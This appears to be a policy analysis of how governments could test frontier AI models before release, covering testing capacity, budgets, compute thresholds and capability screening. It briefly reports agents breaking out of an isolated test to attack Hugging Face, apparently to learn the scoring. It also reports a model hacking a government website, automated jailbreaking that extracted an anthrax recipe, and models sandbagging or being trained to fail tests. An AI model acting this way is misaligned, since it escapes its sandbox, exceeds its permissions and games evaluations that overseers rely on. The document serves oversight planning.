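The five big American developers release about 40 models a year. A tester covering all of them would have about three tests running at once if each took 30 days, or about one if each took ten. UK AISI probably has enough staff for that. On its 2026 budget, CAISI could test all 40 lightly or about ten thoroughly. Neither office can prevent harm that occurs before a developer hands over a model, as happened in July 2026.

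### What fills the days

Testers first need access to the model. The developer can keep it on its own computers and give them a login, or it can copy the weights into a government facility. A login is quicker to arrange, but the developer may be able to see the testers' questions, which is a problem if those are classified. Under the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the developer and the government also have to agree on how to protect a "covered frontier model" before the government gets it. The order uses that term for a model that meets the classified cyber standard.

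Testers then adapt their tools. A model working as an agent needs software that lets it run commands and read the results, and models differ in how well they use it. IFP, a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, noted that testers have to experiment with this software to find out the most a model can do. If they skip this step, the model may look weaker than it is, as may have happened with o1 in 2024.

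Automated tests can run day and night on many copies of the model, so their speed depends on computing power, but people have to read the results. According to IFP, evaluators work through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

Specialists also probe the model by hand. A reporter for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

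After finding problems, the testers write them up and the developer attempts a repair, which the testers may need to check. The testers have little control over how long this takes. If the repair and the check take ten days, a 30-day window leaves 20 days for finding the problems.

Testers rarely publish a full timetable, but some durations are known.

| Work | Duration |
|---|---|
| UK AISI building Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test | Five months |
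| A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy | About 15 hours |
| UK AISI getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026 | About six hours |
| METR testing o3 and o4-mini | 15 days |
| UK AISI publishing its findings on Mythos Preview | Six days after Anthropic announced the model |

The Mythos figure is not the length of the test, because UK AISI may have had the model before the announcement.

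Building the test took far longer than running it. IFP expected that a test suite could last many years before it needed major updates. That looks optimistic now that GPT-6.2 Astra has beaten Zero Energy. Testers have to keep building new tests while they examine new models, and the same specialists often do both jobs.

### How many tests run at once?

A formula from the study of queues gives the average workload:

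tests under way = models arriving per day × days per test

By Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, the average number of tests under way equals the number started per day times the days each one takes. Forty models a year is 0.11 a day, so an average of 3.3 tests are under way if each takes 30 days, and 1.1 if each takes ten. The table also covers the roughly 15 models a year that forecasters expect within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and the 75 models that Epoch AI scored in a year.

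| Models a year | 10-day tests | 30-day tests | 90-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

The job is harder than these averages suggest because developers sometimes release models at nearly the same time. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If a tester had received both models ten days earlier and had one team that needed ten days for each, the team would have finished one on launch day and the other ten days after its release. A second team would have been enough in February, but not in July, when three developers released five models in two days.

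If models arrive at random, the number that need a team at any moment follows the Poisson distribution, as submissions did in the earlier calculation. With an average of 3.3 models needing a team, three teams would be too few 42% of the time. Six teams would be enough about 95% of the time, though on average nearly half of them would have no model to test and could build new tests instead. With ten-day tests, three teams would be enough 97% of the time. Real releases cluster more than random ones, so a tester would need somewhat more spare capacity than this.

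### Staff and budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the working budget at $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress was still considering the request in June.

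A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

IFP estimated that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic testing and related work, and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do. The larger figure includes $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, more than CAISI's whole appropriation. IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, so its estimates may be high. But it pointed out that the administration had prepared its 2027 request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly cyber abilities were improving.

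UK AISI reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that over three years, the annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how deeply each office could test. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. In the table, each person is assumed to work 220 days a year and spend half of them on testing before release.

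| Office | Technical staff | Staff-days per model at 40 models a year | Staff-days per model at 10 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on $10 million | 28 at most | 77 | 308 |
| CAISI on the requested $28 million | 80 at most | 220 | 880 |
| UK AISI | 100 | 275 | 1,100 |

If CAISI tested 40 models a year, it could assign about four people to each for a month. Those four would have to cover cyber, biology, chemistry and safeguards, so they would probably do little beyond the standard tests. If it tested ten models a year, it could assign 15 people to each, but it would first have to choose the right ten. UK AISI could give each of 40 models nearly as much attention as CAISI could give each of ten.

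Even with more money, a government could not hire skilled testers immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that FedScoop covered that the people CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. UK AISI pays most staff no more than £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The New York Times found that some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. Each time such a person leaves, the office loses practical knowledge, such as which tests give misleading results.

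CAISI has also lost leaders. The Associated Press reported that its director was out within days of his appointment in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In October Reuters reported a plan to transfer three senior staff. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to White House decisions. The transfer may speed up decisions, but an office with perhaps 28 technical staff can't easily spare three senior people from testing.

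### Ways to stretch capacity

Two institutes can divide the work, with one concentrating on cyber and the other on biology, or they can reuse each other's results. In early 2025 Scale AI, which prepares data and tests for AI developers, announced a partnership with CAISI that would let a developer test a model once and share the results with several governments' institutes.

American policy has since made such sharing harder. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, a change that Senator Budd raised with the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI can still share results privately, but institutes without a close relationship to it may get none. The White House also briefly had a policy that CAISI should test models before UK AISI, rather than at the same time. If each office needs ten days, testing in turn takes 20 days instead of ten.

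Private evaluators can help test more models. Scale's first test from the partnership has 600 questions about chemistry with both good and bad uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the company had already run it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Running a fixed set of questions on one more model takes little extra work, but it cannot replace a week of experts trying to defeat the safeguards or a long exercise in a simulated network.

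The Federation of American Scientists would rather use research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would add time as well as cost, so this proposal would help more with the depth of testing than with its speed.

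Developers already run their own tests before launch, and a government could ask them to run its tests too, then repeat a sample itself. If a developer misstated three of 20 results, a tester who repeated five at random would have a 60% chance of catching at least one. But the developer would see the questions and could train the model on them, even by accident.

Mowshowitz's *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes a proposal by Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, for the National Security Agency to write a secret test and let anyone submit a model through a portal. The agency would spend few staff hours on each model. The portal would suit automated tests, but someone would still have to read the results and investigate the surprising ones.

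### The 30-day window

The June order provides for at most 30 days of access before a partner release, so a developer that allowed three days would still comply with it.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the final figure as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

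The pace of releases is a good argument for the shorter window. R&D World (2026) cited a tracker showing that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. With a 90-day window, a developer would often have its next model ready before the government had finished with the last one. David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their launches. But they can avoid delays only if they can do their other launch preparations during the testing.

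A long window also delays people who would use the model for defence. In their first month with Mythos Preview, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. If the government had kept the model to itself for another 60 days, many of those flaws would have stayed open longer, though officials could have used the time to fix their own systems.

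A shorter window leaves testers less slack for busy weeks. If several models arrive on the same day and one team needs ten days for each, it can finish one in a 14-day window, three in 30 days and nine in 90. Thirty days would therefore have been enough for the two models of February 2026, even with a single team. Even 90 days is too short to build a test like Zero Energy from scratch, so officials need to build such tests before the model arrives.

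Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, doubted that intelligence agencies could do anything in 30 days to make a model safer. He may be right, but the order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, so officials could use the time to protect the systems the model might attack.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, noted that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered, or for officials to give their views on which partners may have the model afterwards. He worried that officials could use the lack of deadlines to favour some companies, although he thought the order might still be better than the informal arrangements that preceded it.

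Suppose the National Security Agency takes 20 days to decide that a model is covered, testers use their full 30 days, and officials spend another 15 agreeing on partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) pointed out that public release typically follows a partner phase, so suppose also that the partners use the model for 30 days. The public would then get the model after 95 days, and the order limits only 30 of them.

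A developer can shorten the wait by asking early, because the order lets it consult officials about models still under development. But an early answer may be wrong if further training improves the model's cyber abilities. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could also release the model without an answer, though that might anger officials.

A deadline for deciding whether a model is covered would need a rule for what happens if officials miss it. If a model counted as not covered after seven days without a decision, developers could plan, but the agency would let models through when several arrived together and overloaded it. If a model counted as covered until officials decided otherwise, the delay would still have no limit. The White House's unpublished August framework may address this.

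### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack did not require a public release, so a government test due to finish before launch could have come too late.

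Obernolte told the July hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work is. Earlier government testing might have helped if it had revealed that the agents would look for a way out and OpenAI had then strengthened the isolation. But the attack happened during a safety-related test, and government testers run hacking tests too. They need isolation at least as strong, which is a reason not to rush setting up the test environment.

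A government could test models before the developer's own staff and software start using them, then again before the partner release and before the public one. Three ten-day tests of each of 40 models would take as much capacity as one 30-day test of each, an average of 3.3 tests at once by the queue formula. Each test would be less thorough, but the office would see the model earlier. It would also need to know when internal use begins, which developers don't have to disclose. The June order doesn't cover internal use, and Mowshowitz listed this among its weaknesses.

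Even a test before internal use can come too late. AFP reported that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, which became public in September. The model was still in training, so OpenAI had no finished model to hand over for testing. Britain's October budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), but the unit would mostly act after an incident had occurred.

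Someone inside the company would have a better chance of noticing trouble during training. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has argued that the federal government cannot check every model itself and should accredit private organisations to work inside the leading developers. Under her proposal, they would call in federal and state enforcers if a company fell short, so the scheme would no longer be purely voluntary.

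## Can computing power or company size pick out the models that matter?

Training compute and company revenue can help testers decide where to look first, but neither reliably identifies the significant models. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover xAI's Grok-3 but miss OpenAI's GPT-5, a newer and more capable model. A revenue test would cover OpenAI whatever it built, but not a start-up with a strong model and few customers. Lawmakers still use both measures because they can apply them without testing the model.

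### Why lawmakers like these measures

A developer can calculate most of a model's training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer also has to reserve chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

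The European Union relies on this advance knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory passage in the AI Act, explains that developers allocate computing power up front, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it. They should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of finding out. A tester could then set aside staff and negotiate access while the model was still in training. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for open-source models, because controls may be harder to apply after release.

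Large training runs are also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to regulate compute: officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and only a few companies supply the chips. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Revenue is even simpler to use, since a company can look up last year's figure before it trains anything.

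### Five rules and their thresholds

| Rule | What it selects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
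| New York's RAISE Act | Same tests as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Same tests as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under Biden's 2023 order, the 10^26 figure applied only until the Commerce Secretary defined which models companies had to report (Federal Register, 2023). Biden told the Secretary to write that definition and update it regularly. Three states have since written the same number into law.

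None of the four later laws has the order's lower threshold for biological models. These laws cover only general-purpose models, so they would not cover a specialised biology model, however much compute its developer used.

The EU allows exceptions to its computing threshold in both directions. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, but the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It gained the power to enforce developers' duties on 2 August 2026.

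The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two levels of requirements. Any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected the law to be the broadest of its kind in the United States.

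The bill texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the New York law's starting date. The Illinois law, which adds annual independent audits from 2028, was signed by Governor J.B. Pritzker on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three state laws require disclosure rather than a government test, but a tester could use their definitions to decide which models to ask for.

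### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

If *r* is 3, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 9) two years later. A model with that ability would fall below the state thresholds and only just exceed the EU's. After another year it would need 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU's too.

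The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how quickly a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would go out of date at three rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
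| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, which Kumar and Manning warned could strain governments and burden a growing number of developers. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but it would also leave out more models with the abilities that worried lawmakers. *The Closing Window* recommends lowering the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, no compute threshold would work.

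Some officials can change a threshold faster than others. The European Commission can amend the EU's without a new act of parliament, and its *Recital 111* says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The figure was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then has to pass them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, by that deadline it will be about a quarter of what it was when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Illinois agency's first report, which would include any recommended changes, is due in 2029.

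### Strong models with less training compute

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure, but if Epoch is right, a tester who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the more capable model.

The likely explanation is that GPT-5 gained more from later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that such training can improve performance significantly with very little compute. DeepSeek's large gain from V3 to R1 also came from further training.

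*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift threatens rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The state laws partly address this by counting later training toward the compute total. But a stage that uses 1% of the compute would barely change that total, even if it produced a large gain.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's answers and can pass on much of its performance. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the 2025 version of the act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. That version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a start-up that made a $6 million imitation would not have been covered. The definition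 in the later amending bill does not mention distillation.

One remedy is to count the larger model's compute too, as the Commission had recommended. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends the same, and would also count discarded versions so that developers could not leave out much of their work. This works if a company distils its own model, but a company that imitates a rival's model by collecting its answers usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used.

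Modified models raise a similar problem. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The rule exempts thousands of harmless projects, but it would also exempt a company that used a little extra training to give a published model a dangerous ability.

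### Extra computing at the time of use

Users can get more out of a finished model by using more compute when they run it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The compute used for those attempts doesn't count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

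The example exaggerates the effect, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that gains tend to level off until researchers find better methods. A GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* favours including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is more doubtful, because a threshold that counted it would depend on how someone used the model. This objection is strong for testing before release, when the developer cannot know how much compute customers will use. Testers who have the model can run it with generous amounts of compute to see what it does, but they may never receive it if models are selected for testing by a threshold based on training compute.

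### The debate over compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised fixed compute thresholds in 2024 as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, though they accepted that it was "one tool among many". They considered it misguided to debate whether thresholds based on a model's abilities would be better, because those could supplement a compute threshold.

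The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's criticism is strongest against using compute to measure how dangerous a model is. Compute can more easily serve as a first filter, which only has to avoid missing dangerous models. Flagging a harmless model wastes some of the tester's time, but nobody corrects the mistake when the filter misses a dangerous one, because that model never reaches the tester.

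A first filter should therefore have a low threshold. By Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would include both Grok-3 and GPT-5, while 10^26 would exclude GPT-5. The lower threshold would also include dozens of other models, so the tester would need a way to sort them without much work. Heim and Koessler's argument is fairly convincing for large developers at 10^25, but a fixed threshold of 10^26 already looks too high.

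In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether a rule should depend on computations and cost or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that compute thresholds were the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. In September 2025 Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which probably made an imprecise threshold easier to accept.

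More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* added to Hooker's list of problems without abandoning compute, describing distillation, fine-tuning and compute at the time of use as ways for a capable model to stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler had already suggested one improvement, "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better training methods. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date. If methods have improved threefold a year, the effective compute is nine times as high, or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If they have improved 60-fold a year, it is 7.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Regulators would have to agree on the rate before they could apply the rule, and a developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

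### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A moving threshold covers every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, such as a tenth. This keeps the testing workload fairly steady, but the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls.

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, and that this amount quadruples each year. Suppose also that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.

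| Time | Moving threshold | Compute needed for the ability | Would the rule catch a model that just has the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes |
| After one year | 2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
| After two years | 8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |

After two years, a developer could produce the ability with about 1/72 of the compute that would trigger a test. That may be tolerable if testers have already seen the ability in a leading model and officials have had time to prepare, but it is more worrying if the later model has weaker safeguards or anyone can download it.

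Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. If one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold. Most other companies' next models could then drop out of testing, even if they were more capable than the ones already tested.

### Rules that cover the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that rules for frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such rules would cover OpenAI whether or not GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5. Officials could apply them to a developer without first deciding whether an update counted as a new model.

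A developer-based rule can also cover what happens before release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A tester that received similar reports could learn about a model while it was still only in internal use.

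Under a rule based on company size, the tester still has to choose among a developer's many releases. SB 53 narrows the list by applying most of its duties to a company's models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But a compute threshold can miss important models. If GPT-5 was below it, those duties would not have applied to GPT-5, despite OpenAI's revenue.

Revenue is also an imperfect test. SB 53 counts all sales by a developer and its affiliates, so Google's advertising income helps qualify Google DeepMind as large. Passing the test therefore shows that a company can afford the paperwork, but it reveals little about the company's models. The test also lags behind growth, so a company with $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

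A start-up can train a frontier model with investors' money before it has many customers. New York's original law would have covered such a company based on its spending on compute, but the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million on a model above 10^26 FLOP would have counted as a large developer under the original law, but has only the basic duties under the amended one. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need another law.

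The table compares three of these tests on four hypothetical models.

| Model | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Developer's revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's strong model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large company's strong model, 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up's strong model, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start-up's strong distilled model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |

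A tester who asked for every model that met at least one test would get the first three. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would catch the fourth, along with many ordinary models. The EU could cover the fourth model without changing the threshold, because the Commission can consider a model's users, autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it. But someone would first have to notice how capable the model was, and neither its compute nor the start-up's revenue would prompt them to look.

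## Can models be chosen by what they can do?

Models can be chosen only partly by what they can do. A model is significant because of its abilities, and nobody knows a new model's abilities until someone has tested it. A short test on every candidate can find most of the significant models with much less work than testing them all in full, but it will miss some.

Under the June 2026 order, the American government selects models by ability, using a secret threshold that covers only cyber skills. UK AISI has mainly tested the models it expected to be most capable, and accepts that it could miss some risky ones.

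### Evidence available before a full test

A tester can start with a forecast, but should allow for its error. Suppose a developer's last three models solved 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks. A simple forecast for the next one is 50%. If such forecasts are typically wrong by 15 points, the model could easily reach 60%, so a tester who wants to see every model that can solve 60% should ask for it.

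Forecasts don't require access to the model, but they are least accurate for sudden jumps in ability, which matter most. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on every attempt.

Developers test their own models before launch, so they are usually the first to know what a model can do. A government could ask them to submit any model that passes a stated score on their own tests. This would cost the government little, but companies use different tests, so the same score can mean different things at two companies. A developer whose model is close to that score would also have a reason to test it less thoroughly, for example by giving it fewer attempts at each task.

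Testing can also begin during training, using the copies of the unfinished model that developers save. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposes testing a model once its scores on general benchmarks pass the previous best. That could warn officials well before release. But a model can improve a lot in the later stages of training, as GPT-5 probably did, so a low score halfway through is weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

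A screening test gives more direct evidence. It is a short, cheap test that the tester runs on every candidate to decide which ones get a full test. UK AISI has described a system with three levels:

- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of testing with some work by experts, if the light tests suggest that a dangerous ability has grown.
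- **Elevated:** several weeks of expert attacks on the model, sometimes with studies of people using it, if the jump in ability is large or the standard tests cause concern.

UK AISI called this a pilot and an ideal that it was still working towards.

### Screening 60 models

Suppose a tester has 60 candidate models, of which six are significant. The screening test flags 90% of the significant models and wrongly flags 15% of the other 54. On average, it gives these results:

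| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Other | 54 | 8.1 | 45.9 |
| Total | 60 | 13.5 | 46.5 |

The tester would run 13 or 14 full tests instead of 60. About 40% of those tests would be on significant models, compared with 10% if the tester picked models at random.

How much work screening saves depends on how long the screening test takes. If a full test occupies a team for 30 days, testing all 60 models takes 1,800 team-days. With a five-day screening test, the total is 60 × 5 for screening plus 13.5 × 30 for full tests, or 705 team-days. If the screening test takes ten days, which is within UK AISI's range once quality checks and reporting are included, the total rises to 1,005.

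If the screening test has a 10% chance of missing each of the six significant models, independently of the others, it will miss 0.6 models on average and have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of missing at least one. The tester can reduce that chance by flagging models at a lower score, but then has to run more full tests. The table compares three cut-offs, with hypothetical rates for each.

| Cut-off | Significant models flagged | Other models flagged | Full tests | Average missed | Chance of missing at least one |
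|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 5% | 7.2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Middle | 90% | 15% | 13.5 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Low | 98% | 35% | 24.8 | 0.1 | 11% |

On its 2026 budget, CAISI could thoroughly test about ten models a year. If the 60 candidates arrived over a year, CAISI could use only the high cut-off and would probably miss at least one significant model. Testing the models selected by the low cut-off would take more than twice CAISI's capacity, not counting the staff who run the screening tests.

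Real rates would be hard to measure, because a tester discovers a missed model only by giving it a full test or when it causes harm. The AI Security Institute said that how far light tests can stand in for thorough ones is an open scientific question. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of cyber task, so a short test that included the wrong kind could miss a model that is good at hacking.

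### Models that score below their ability

Some models do worse in a test than they could. The tester's software may not suit the model, as happened with o1 in 2024. A developer could also train a model to fail the kinds of task the developer expects testers to set, and UK AISI has noted concerns that future systems might be manipulated to fail particular tests. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging.

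Suppose two of the six significant models underperform so badly that the screening test has only a 30% chance of flagging each. The test would then flag an average of 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.2 significant models and miss 1.8, three times as many as before. The total number of flagged models would fall only from 13.5 to 12.3, so the tester probably wouldn't notice the problem from its workload.

Lowering the cut-off helps if these models score just below it, but much less if they score as low as ordinary models, because the tester would then have to flag most of those too.

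Random checks are not very efficient either. If the tester fully tested five randomly chosen models from the roughly 48 that the screening test had not flagged, it would find an average of only 0.19 of the 1.8 missed models. Choosing the five with the most surprising scores would work better. For example, a model that writes excellent software but fails simple hacking tasks is worth testing fully, because programming and hacking require many of the same skills.

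Testers can also try harder to find out what the model can do. UK AISI's methods include rewording the instructions, adding software tools, breaking the safeguards and giving the model extra training on similar tasks. But every addition slows the screening test, which is useful only if it takes much less time and money than a full one.

### How UK AISI chooses models

In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models it expected to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the time. It could use training compute to identify them, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The institute acknowledged that its approach was "not perfect and could miss other systems that may pose risk", and it wanted a better way to predict which models would make a worrying jump in ability.

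This approach partly avoids the circularity, because a tester can estimate general ability from a model's size, its developer's record and early benchmark scores. It would tend to miss a specialised model with poor general ability, or a strong model trained cheaply. UK AISI published this account before changing its name in February 2025 and may now use a different method. Its 2026 study of protein models suggests that it now also examines some specialised models, at least after release.

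UK AISI also listed reasons to test a released model again. The developer might connect it to web search, train it further for a specialised field, or let customers do their own fine-tuning. Other people might discover a new jailbreak or write better software for running agents. Either could push the model past a danger threshold without any change by its developer. A tester who selects models by ability therefore can't rely on a single decision about each one.

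### The cyber threshold in the June order

Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to work out how to select models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work. Section 3 of the order sets out this process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities and keep it up to date.
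2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
4. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department.
5. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners.

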